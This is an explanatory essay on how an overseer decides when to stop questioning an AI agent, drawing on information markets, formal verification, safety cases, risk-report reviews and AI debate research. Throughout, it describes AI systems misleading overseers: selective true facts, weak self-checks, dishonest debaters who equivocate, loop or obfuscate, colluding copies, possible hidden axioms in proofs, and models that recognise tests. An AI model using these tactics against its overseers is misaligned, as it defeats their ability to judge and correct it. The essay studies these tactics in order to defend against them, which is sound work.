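People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews unaided. Their judgements captured only about a fifth of what an ideal reasoner could have gained from the text, so explanations had plenty of room to help. Guo and colleagues estimate that the similar reviews could have raised accuracy by roughly 10 points and the highlighted words by 15, and people got most of that benefit. For the book and beer reviews, nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to what people already used, so the disappointing result there was predictable. Guo and colleagues suggest testing people without explanations first to see whether there is anything to gain.

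The 7-point rise in accuracy with random highlights is harder to interpret, because those highlights contained no information about the model. The interval for this gain overlaps with the one for real highlights. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. A measured improvement in people's decisions is good evidence that showing them the explanation helped, but not that its content did.

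In a third demonstration, an AI model stood in for a human auditor and judged whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. It saw descriptions of one to five features of that model's internal activity. For an ideal reasoner, descriptions after the third added little, but the stand-in's gain in accuracy kept growing, from 2 points with three descriptions to 4 with five. If people are similar, relying on a calculation that assumes an ideal reasoner would mean stopping too early.

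Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that the next answer will help much just because it is an explanation.

### Whose estimate is it?

Researchers can calculate these values because they know the right answers. The engineer has only her own estimate of the chance of error, which the agent has influenced.

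Suppose she first puts the chance of error at 4%. The agent then tells her that it found no errors in 500 sampled matches, and she lowers her estimate to 0.3%. She calculates that another answer is now worth 0.6, so she stops. But if the agent checked the sample by comparing the same two fields again, the real chance of error is still about 4%, and another perfect answer would have been worth 8. Because she believes the misleading answer, she also thinks it isn't worth checking. This is probably the rule's main weakness, because she can follow it correctly and still stop too soon.

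The agent doesn't have to say anything false. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster first gives an event a probability of 0.1. One true fact raises this to 0.4, and a second lowers it to 0.2. The first fact could be that the agent's sample was clean, and the second could be how the agent checked it.

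The forecaster reports a probability *x* and scores log *x* if the event happens and log(1 − *x*) if it doesn't. An explainer knows two facts, and its reward is the improvement the forecaster expects in her score after hearing what it tells her. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh put the improvement at log 4 for the first fact alone and log 2 for both, so the explainer stops after the first. Those figures assume the event happens. Their own definition of value requires averaging over both outcomes, which gives gains of about 0.31 and 0.04 and makes the incentive to stop even stronger.

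Someone who knew both facts would see that hearing only the first made the forecast worse than hearing neither. If the true probability is 0.2, moving the forecast from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the expected score by about 0.05.

### Information about information

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose two repairs. The first is for markets in which people buy information. These markets face what economists call the buyer's inspection paradox: a buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and once she has seen it she has no need to pay. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, avoids this problem by having a language model inspect the information, decide whether to buy it, and forget whatever it doesn't buy.

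But the model may also need help judging what it inspects. The LessWrong post *reinforcement learning from market feedback and other uses* gives the example of a seller who advertises that only 5 in 1,000 appliances were faulty in a test. A buyer would want to know that the industry average is 1 in 1,000, or that no such test took place. She might then want information about those claims too.

In the recursive version, each decision about what to buy is a new decision problem, and sellers can offer further information for it, down to a fixed depth *N*. The buyer's model decides on the deepest purchases first and works back up to the original decision. It keeps everything it has bought and forgets the offers it turned down.

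A person must retain the information she acquires until she makes her decision. Suppose someone can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. The first round of information is that legumes are toxic and rice is unhealthy, and the second is that boiling removes the toxins. If she uses the second round only to decide what information to acquire in the first, and then loses it, she will eat rice because she no longer knows that boiling makes legumes safe.

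Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that this protocol's expected payoff, calculated before the buyer knows what information sellers will offer, is at least as high as that of any other protocol of the same depth in which decisions can use only purchased information. They take any other such protocol, replace its choices with the recursive ones one level at a time, and show that no replacement lowers the expected payoff.

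They also acknowledge that the result isn't optimal in hindsight, since it would always have been cheaper to make the same final decision without paying for the information that led to it. The theorem also assumes an ideal Bayesian reasoner and takes the depth as given. The buyer never sees the fact that would bring 0.4 back to 0.2 if it lies one level below *N*, or if the only seller who knows it prefers to keep quiet. The second case is close to the engineer's position when the agent is her only source.

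### Paying explainers in hindsight

The second repair is for training AI models, and generalises an earlier proposal called market making. Several copies of a model, all with the same knowledge, take turns adding information until a copy expects to gain nothing by adding more. The evaluator waits until then to estimate what each contribution was worth, using everything she has heard, and rewards each copy accordingly.

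In the forecasting example, a copy that revealed only the first fact would now lose about 0.05, because the next copy could earn about 0.09 by adding the second. The first copy earns about 0.04 if it reveals both at the start. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, in equilibrium, the first copy gives the most valuable information that no later copy could profitably extend, and the later copies add nothing. They warn against fixing the number of copies in advance, because the copies might then collude.

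This moves the decision about when to stop from the person who knows less to systems that know more, and removes the reward for stopping at a half-truth. It can still suppress a truth that costs a lot to defend. Suppose the deletion is right, but an objection that costs little to make would make it look wrong, and answering that objection would cost 100. The first copy won't argue for the deletion, because another copy would raise the objection and answering it would cost too much. The engineer then rejects a good deletion. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the resulting loss can never exceed some measure of the cost of defence, but they haven't proved it. They have built a working server for the market version, but report no experiment on whether either repair improves people's decisions.

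An engineer without such a system can still make her estimate less dependent on the agent. If an audit found that 4% of the agent's past deletions were wrong, she can start from 4%. If 3% were wrong even among those with a clean sample, a clean sample should lower her estimate only to 3%, not 0.3%, and another perfect answer is still worth 6. She can also ask for the second fact by asking the agent which true fact would most reduce her confidence, though it may not answer well.

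### Deciding how long to decide

The rule has so far ignored the effort this arithmetic takes. Accounting for it leads to a regress, which Conlisk (1996) describes in *Why Bounded Rationality?*. Let *P* be the original problem, whether to approve. Since thinking takes effort, there is a second problem, *F*(*P*), of how long to think about *P*. Solving *F*(*P*) also takes thought, which creates *F*²(*P*), the problem of how long to think about *F*(*P*), and so on. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the same objection to reasoning about the effort that reasoning takes.

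The second problem is also not always easier than the first. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that several problems of this kind are computationally hard. One of them, choosing a limited number of enquiries to find out which state the world is in, is close to the engineer's problem.

Conlisk advises considering only *P* and *F*(*P*) in practice. He quotes the economist Leif Johansen, who thought that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds". Conlisk admits that someone who can't solve *P* perfectly may not solve *F*(*P*) perfectly either. People who face similar problems repeatedly might learn how much thought they need, though he considers the conditions for this delicate. An engineer who reviews hundreds of similar requests has a better chance than most people of learning this, provided she hears about her mistakes.

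Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives a mathematical answer. He starts with the actions available to a person, adds every way of deliberating about them, then every way of deliberating about those, and continues beyond all the finite levels. He proves that another round eventually adds nothing new. The model then contains every option as the person perceives it, and she picks the one that seems best. Lipman stresses that economists go through this sequence to build their model, and that the person doesn't have to think it through.

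Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that people with limited minds face the problem such a model describes. He also rejects Jon Elster's suggestion that one should stop at some level once things are good enough. People often do this, but Elster needed to show why it is rational, and deciding what counts as "good enough" can take further deliberation.

Thorstad proposes judging each level separately. He uses the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They may have been reasonable to rely on quick thinking, because checking every thought would take too much effort, but their answer is still wrong. Likewise, the engineer might be right to stop after three questions but wrong to approve, if the evidence she had by then favoured refusing.

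This view also eases the regress. Stopping is rational if it is in fact the best option at that level by her own standards, whether or not she has calculated that it is. But the view gives her no method for meeting this requirement.

A policy can determine when to stop. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* discusses judging a decision-maker's design as a whole instead of each act of deliberation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) applies a related idea to a program that spends resources on each piece of evidence about a yes-or-no question and learns in advance when to stop. A company could similarly decide once how many questions a deletion requires at each level of possible loss. If that decision took 500 units of effort and covered 10,000 requests, it would add 0.05 units to each request.

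The policy should set a minimum amount of questioning beforehand, based on the company's own records, that the engineer may exceed but not reduce. Without this minimum, if she recalculates after every reply whether to continue, one reassuring answer can end the questioning.

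## Stopping at a step that can be checked

A minimum number of questions doesn't protect the engineer much if the agent supplies every answer. Another rule lets her end a branch of questioning once it reaches a leaf, a claim she can check directly without trusting the agent or relying on further argument. Foundationalists give much the same advice about belief in general.

The step where an explanation stops has to be true and has to support whatever the agent built on it. The logician Lewis Carroll showed that the second requirement can start its own regress.

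### Achilles and the Tortoise

In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", which Carroll published in 1895, the Tortoise takes an argument from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too. Months later Achilles is still writing down steps, and by the Tortoise's count there are a thousand and one.

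The premises Achilles adds are all true, but they don't help, because someone still has to draw the conclusion no matter how many premises there are, and drawing it is not another premise. Logicians therefore distinguish an argument's premises from its rules of inference, which are rules for moving from premises to a conclusion. Achilles' mistake is to keep turning the rule into another premise.

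An overseer can get caught in the same way. Suppose the engineer accepts that two records match on email address and birth date, and that any two records matching on both are duplicates. If she then asks why it follows that these two are duplicates, the agent can only give her Carroll's C. She would do better to ask whether the second premise is true, since the twins show that it isn't.

### How a proof checker escapes

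A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts or rejects it. Lean and Rocq are two widely used examples. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that formalising a proof means converting its reasoning into a form that computers can check automatically.

Suppose a checker has accepted *P* and "if *P* then *Q*". Its program contains an instruction that lets it accept *Q*. The proof contains no argument for this instruction, because the checker just carries it out. If the Tortoise submitted C as an extra premise, the checker would store C and still accept Z at the step that derives Z.

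In Lean, a proof of "if *P* then *Q*" is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. Applying this function to a proof of *P* gives a proof of *Q*. Lean checks that the function's input is a proof of *P*, much as a compiler can check that the inputs to an addition function are numbers.

The Tortoise could still ask why anyone should trust the instruction, but he would ask only once, about one program, instead of at every step of every proof. People can read that program, test it, and write a second one to compare it with.

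A fluent argument that would satisfy an overseer has no effect on a proof checker. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing formal proofs suits language models well because "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. If the agent writes 30 drafts and only one is valid, the 29 failures don't make that proof any less valid.

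### What remains to be trusted

The overseer still has to trust three things. The first is the kernel, the small part of the checker that decides whether each step is valid. Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the kernel, partly because people have verified its code. But that verification also needed a checker, so some doubt remains. Accidental errors are unlikely to get through. A more serious worry is a capable model that searches for a flaw, and Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now discuss new Lean proofs with that possibility in mind.

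The second is the axioms, the statements a proof may use without proving them. Anyone who can add an axiom can assume what they are trying to prove, and anything can be proved from two axioms that contradict each other. But a program can list the axioms a proof uses. The company Succinct looked for such tricks after having Claude verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the company never caught Claude quietly adding an axiom. Succinct did find a mistake in the trusted definitions that had weakened a theorem. Claude had proved the stronger version anyway, though the weaker one would have been easier.

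The third and usually hardest thing to check is whether the formal statement matches what people meant by it. Suppose the agent offers the engineer a formal proof about its deletion program. The proof could establish any of several things about each record the program deletes.

| What the agent proves about each deleted record | What the program could still do |
|---|---|
| It matches another record in the original database on email address and birth date | Delete both records in a matching pair |
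| It matches a record that remains | Delete one of the twins, and all but one of the customers for whom both fields are blank |
| It belongs to the same person as a record that remains | Nothing of this kind, but the database alone can't prove it |

A valid proof of the first statement would pass any checker, yet the company could still lose every customer who had a duplicate. The second statement is better, but an engineer could easily approve it without thinking of blank fields. The third is what she wants, but it is about people, and the database contains only what somebody typed about them.

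Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, therefore argue that now that proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty lies in modelling the program and writing the specification, the formal statement of what it must do. They work for a company that sells such services, but the table supports their claim. They discuss a case in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a model formalise one of the company's own software packages, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They think a run that leaves everything to the model finds bugs very effectively but doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. In such a run, the model writes both the specification and the proof, so it sets the standard its own proof has to meet.

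### No crashes in 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published the largest demonstration so far of what such proofs can cover. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that programmers use to build other software.

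The researchers started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a formal statement that the program never crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs. For any input under 64 megabytes, each one exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

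Nobody will read the proofs, which run to about 180 million lines according to the Russian news site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The first formal proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark of the field in 2005, took about 60,000 lines, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts. Rocq's kernel has checked the 180 million lines, so an overseer has to understand only what they prove.

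That is narrower than "these libraries are safe". The proofs concern programs compiled for one type of processor, RISC-V, running a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of the processor and of the Linux operating system. If the model differs from the real machine, the guarantee may fail. The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the test program uses. And for the most part they rule out crashes, not wrong answers. A calendar library that gave the wrong date every time could pass, provided it did so without crashing. (Claude did go further in one case that OpenNET mentions, proving that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard.)

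Some of the libraries passed only after Claude patched bugs in them, so a company that still runs the old version doesn't have the guarantee. Anthropic published the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications it failed to prove. Those failures are useful to an overseer, who would otherwise see only the successes.

Keles thinks people should stop talking about "formally verified software" and say which of its properties have been verified. This seems right. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a hostile account of a rival approach, describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in a lower-level component it relied on. Users who had heard that the library was "verified" had no reason to ask about that component.

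The part of a proof that people have to trust can be large even when it is a small share of the whole. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, which are one line for every 250 lines of proof but would still fill a 520-page book at 50 lines to a page. An AI agent also helped to write the specifications, under human guidance. An overseer who isn't a specialist can't check them herself and can only find out who did.

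Keles also points out that a reported bug is much easier to check than a proof of correctness. Anybody can run the one input a bug report describes, but a proof covers all inputs, and one mistake in its trusted part can invalidate it. For the engineer, "the program deletes this customer, who is not a duplicate" is therefore a much better leaf than "the program never deletes a customer who is not a duplicate".

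### Was it Yang–Mills theory?

Even in mathematics, experts can have a good deal left to judge after a computer has checked a proof. Mathematics ought to be the easiest place to stop at a checked proof, since there is no database to compare with the outside world. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. It gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, and the committee withheld it from the public while assessing it.

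*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes the hard question as "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Douglas and colleagues didn't have to look for an invalid step. A theorem of this kind states that an object meeting a list of conditions exists, and if the list is too short, a different object might also meet it. Early in November, they compared the Lean definitions with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and found that OpenAI's first formal theorem fell slightly short because it didn't guarantee that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They then formulated stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

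OpenAI's claim was true, but anyone who stopped when Lean accepted the first theorem would have believed it on insufficient grounds. More checking by Lean could not have revealed this. It took people who knew what Yang–Mills theory was supposed to be, and overseers often lack that knowledge.

The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean doesn't check that either.

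Announcements of other proofs can also differ from the theorems. OpenAI included a Lean version when it published its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published claim was narrower than the one OpenAI had announced.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Antipov (2026) reports in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* that, as of mid-November, nobody could fully make sense of the Yang–Mills proof. Whether this matters depends on what one wants from a proof. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, think it matters a great deal. In their declaration, published by Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major open problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for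 conceptual understanding. Traditionally, a solution was a sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI will produce a great many statements marked true or false without such ideas.

*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that no individual can fully absorb the thousands of pages that prove the classification of finite simple groups. In his view, formally verified machine proofs simply add to the tools available. The other reply, by Levent Doğan, accepts that knowing a theorem is true differs from understanding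 why, but blames universities for rewarding output long before AI arrived.

Both sides can be right about different uses. Someone applying a theorem needs to know exactly what it states and that it is true, and a checked proof can establish that it is true. Finding the next theorem probably requires the ideas behind the proof. Because justification and explanation are different, a checkable step can satisfy the engineer's request for reasons to believe without satisfying her request for an explanation.

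### Safety cases

Most of what the engineer needs to know cannot be formally proved. Nobody can prove in Lean that two records belong to one person, or that the company would notice a mistake in time. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have long handled such claims by writing a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They split the main claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims until each branch ends in evidence that someone can inspect. Researchers have begun to sketch safety cases for AI, including one for systems trained by debate.

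A small one for the deletion might make the main claim that no customer will permanently lose an account. This could rest on two sub-claims: that the company would learn of any wrongly deleted customer within 30 days, and that it could restore the record at any time in that period. For the first, the engineer could look up how long customers took to complain after earlier mistakes. She can check the second by restoring a few records from the backup onto a test machine. Neither sub-claim depends on what the agent says about its sample.

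The main claim depends on both leaves being true, and in a larger case the doubt about each leaf adds up. If a claim depends on 20 leaves, each 99% likely to be true and independent of the others, the chance that all are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The main claim could therefore be too doubtful to act on even if each branch ended at a reasonable place.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way to write safety cases. Three of its requirements affect where a branch may end.

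One requirement is that the argument include a statement of why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them, with support for that statement. It resembles Carroll's premise C, which adds nothing because A and B already imply Z. Here the statement is needed, because the two sub-claims about the deletion don't imply the main claim. For example, a customer might complain on day 29 and the restoration might take two days, so the argument also needs the factual claim that restoring a record takes less than a day, which somebody can check.

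They also separate a measurement from the useful conclusion people draw from it. "The agent compared 500 pairs and found no mismatch" is a measurement. "At most 0.6% of the pairs are wrong" is a conclusion, and drawing it requires a reason to think the comparison could have detected a wrong pair. The agent that checked its sample by comparing the same two fields again had a good measurement, but its chain failed at the next step because it had no such reason.

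Finally, reviewers must look for reasons to doubt the case and record them in it. Bloomfield and Rushby call these doubts defeaters. Those making the case can refute a doubt with evidence, change the system or the argument to remove it, or openly accept it as a remaining risk and show that the risk is small enough. For example, a colleague records that twins may share an email address. The engineer compares first names, finds 180 pairs that differ, and removes them from the batch. The doubt stays in the file with her answer, so the next reviewer can judge whether the answer was adequate. It would need another look if, for instance, some twins have only an initial in the first-name field.

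Recording doubts makes it harder for reviewers to stop just because an argument reads well. It can't guarantee that anybody thought of the right doubt, though, and a refutation can itself have a defeater. At some point the reviewers have to judge that they have searched enough.

### A conclusion accepted for other reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend, divides the argument into eight claims. Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning roughly that the company has considered the right dangers. Assurance 2.0 calls for this kind of statement because without it, the other claims could all be true and the argument could still overlook a danger.

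Claim 3 is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations without the company knowing about it. Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained these models, and tests of the finished models. Each sub-claim on its own is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

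Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such misalignment starts at 20%, and that each of the four kinds of evidence would look reassuring half the time if the model were misaligned and always if it weren't. If the four are independent, the chance falls to about 1.5%. If a single flaw would make all four misleading together, it falls only to about 11%. One possible shared flaw is that models may recognise when they are being tested, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument. Assurance 2.0 would also require Anthropic to answer this problem or show how much risk it leaves.

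METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with the conclusion, and their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low as of July. But they based this guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

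So Anthropic had reached a place where it was willing to stop, and an outside reader wasn't willing to stop there. Part of the trouble was that METR could see the argument but couldn't inspect most of what lay beneath it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Even that made a difference, because examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who stopped at the published claim about monitoring would have stopped too early, and could not have known it. (Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR says that it changed none of its conclusions.)

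METR received extensive non-public data for its next review, which covered the risks from AI that automates research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR still disagreed with Anthropic after seeing more of the evidence, but had firmer grounds for doing so.

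An overseer can reasonably accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, but the decision then depends on a different leaf. For example, METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable, whatever happens to Anthropic's safeguards. Similarly, the engineer could approve the deletion because she has tested the backup, even if the agent hasn't convinced her that the records are duplicates. She should write down that the backup was her reason, so that nobody reuses her approval after the company stops making backups.

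## Stopping when no challenge remains

A claim that the engineer can check ends one branch of an argument, but a long argument may have thousands of branches, and she has time for only a few. Under the default-and-challenge view, she could let each claim stand until somebody gave a specific reason to doubt it, but she may know too little about databases to think of one. AI debate gives her a challenger that knows as much as the system it challenges.

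Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person who knows less than either decides who won. Each system earns its reward by winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The corresponding rule is to stop explaining when no disputed objection remains.

### How a debate narrows

The judge only has to settle the point still in dispute. Suppose one system claims that the deletion will not remove any customer, and its opponent objects that some matching records belong to different people. The first system replies that two people would not share both an email address and a birth date. The opponent then points to two matching records with the first names Anna and Maria. The debate now depends on whether Anna and Maria are the same person, which the engineer can find out without looking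 at the rest of the 40,000 records.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) compare debate to a game of Go. One game follows a single path through an enormous number of possible moves, but if both players are strong, its result is evidence about which moves were best.

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tried debate with people playing the part of the AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe how the debaters argued over tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered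 the conversation away from the weak parts of the argument. So the team wrote stricter rules:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each gives two to four supporting claims, in a total of 250 characters.
2. Each debater may object to any part of the other's argument, including its overall structure.
3. Each debater concedes or disputes the objections to its own argument.
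4. If a disputed objection remains, it becomes the subject of a new round. (To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.)
5. The debate stops when it reaches a fixed depth limit or when nobody disputes any objection. The judge then decides whether the last claim is better with the objection or without it, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

In the team's example, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support this, it claims that five of them are no greater than 10, and to support that, it claims that two lie between 5 and 10. The judge can immediately see that only 7 does, so the debater loses the argument about all the primes up to 20.

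If a debate stops before the depth limit, the judge has to decide what the lack of dispute means. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that any conceded objection was probably valid and that no other claim had an obvious flaw, but they were "pretty sure" that this was not quite correct. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success. Its opponent may concede a bad objection if contesting it would hurt its own chances more. So what the judge should infer from a concession depends on the debaters' tactics, which depend on what they expect the judge to infer.

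The judge also assumes that at least one debater is honest, so anything both accept counts as true. That seems risky if the debaters are copies of one model. If both believed that an email address and a birth date identify one person, neither would mention the case of Anna and Maria.

### Paying to go deeper

A depth limit ends a debate but doesn't stop a debater from wasting it. If a random draw decides who picks the next topic, a dishonest debater can return to the same question each time it picks, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge can understand. Barnes and Christiano call this looping in *Debate update* (2020) and address it by charging a fee.

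At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they would give up a small part of their score to go one level deeper. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, it gives up those points and chooses the next topic. If both would, a random draw decides which one does this.

A comment on Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) explains why this defeats circular arguments. Suppose the agent says that matching on two fields is enough because the 500 sampled matches were correct, and that they were correct because they matched on two fields. By default, the judge trusts a claim only if both debaters accept it, so the challenger just gives a different answer and declines to spend points on another round. If the agent declines too, the judge sees two unsupported answers and has no reason to believe the agent's. If the agent spends points, the next round returns it to its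 original claim, and it must spend more. By the depth limit, it has lost part of its score and still hasn't supported its answer.

An endless chain of new justifications fails for the same reason. But a debater can accept the fee if its argument ends in something the judge can check, because it then expects to win. Under the rule, nobody has to prove that a chain is circular or endless, which would be hard to do from inside the debate.

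These rules have a drawback. According to the same discussion, an answer backed only by an endless argument draws with an answer that has no argument at all. Some true beliefs have no argument behind them. An experienced database administrator may be right that a batch "looks wrong" without being able to break the judgement down into steps, so she couldn't beat an agent that argues in circles.

### Questioning an earlier copy

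Narrowing a debate to one small claim removes the context that made the claim's words clear, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose it argues that the 40,000 records are duplicates and that duplicates are safe to delete. If "duplicate" means a record that matches another on two fields, the first statement is true but the second is false. If it means a second record of the same person, the second statement is closer to the truth, but the first is false because some of the matching records belong to twins. Whichever statement the challenger attacks, the debater can say it meant the other definition.

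Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in their physics debates. One debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble in one step, and only the ice in the next. Judges found the switch hard to follow when the honest debater had only a few words to explain it.

Their remedy is cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from when it made the original statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If copies keep giving the same definition, the challenger attacks whichever statement that definition makes false. If they give different definitions, the challenger shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time until someone quotes it.

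This is hard to do with people, because they can't forget the past hour, but easy with software. An engineer could do something similar without a debate. She could ask a fresh copy of the agent, which hasn't heard her worry about twins, exactly what it means by "duplicate". Barnes and colleagues admit that a very evasive debater might still find a way around the rule.

### Stopping when predictions settle

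Hubinger's market making replaces the two debaters with a predictor and a persuader. The predictor estimates what a person will end up believing. The persuader then shows her whatever will move her belief furthest from that estimate. The predictor makes a new estimate, and the process repeats until its estimates stop changing. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the persuader.

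Suppose the prediction is that the engineer will be 90% confident that the deletion is safe. The persuader tells her about twins, and her confidence drops to 30%. The predictor changes its prediction to 30%, so the persuader can now gain only by moving her away from that figure, perhaps by showing her that the batch contains no twins. Hubinger compares the predictor to a market price. If anyone could profit by revealing a fact that moved the price, a steady price would suggest that no such fact was left.

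Stopping when no challenge remains is better than stopping when the overseer feels satisfied, because she has to hear whatever would most change her mind. It also isn't limited to two positions. But readers of the proposal raised several objections.

An overseer whose mind is settled may still be wrong. A false argument may convince her more than any true reply, and Hubinger accepts that this could happen even after she has heard every counterargument. An early message might also persuade her to stop reading, after which nothing would change her mind. One commenter imagines asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it ever since, so a process that stopped after a fixed number of messages would report whatever that person happened to think at the time.

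There may also be no settled point. If, for each belief she could hold, something would change her mind, the persuader can always prove the latest prediction wrong, and the process would cycle without stopping.

The objection closest to the regress of reasons concerns shortcuts. To avoid enormously long arguments, Hubinger would let the persuader cite the predictor's answers to other questions. A commenter points out that "8 − 5 = 2" could then rest on the answer "2 + 5 = 8", and "2 + 5 = 8" on the answer "8 − 5 = 2". The algebra that links the two statements is correct, so a person who could check only the algebra would accept both, although both are false. (With real sums she would notice, but the commenter has much longer equations in mind.)

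Hubinger replies that the overseer could insist that each answer rest on a simpler one. That works for adding up a list, where a shorter list is simpler, but it is unclear what would count as simpler in most arguments about whether to delete something. Debate has some advantage because the judge sees a whole path through the argument, and an opponent can point out circular reasoning if the full circle lies within that path.

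### When nobody can find the flaw

These rules all assume that a challenger who knows an argument is wrong can find the error. Barnes and Christiano found that challengers often can't, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Factoring it would be extremely hard, but a fast test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes and offers the test's result, with a proof that the test is reliable.

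The dishonest debater says no. It chooses a number *X* such that a factor seems as likely to lie below *X* as above it, and argues:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.
- So it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the two premises is false, but not which, so it has to guess. If it could always tell, it could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range. After each guess, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again, and the honest one guesses again. If only one of the final ranges contains a factor, 20 guesses in a row lead to it in about one debate in a million. Otherwise the debate ends at a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins.

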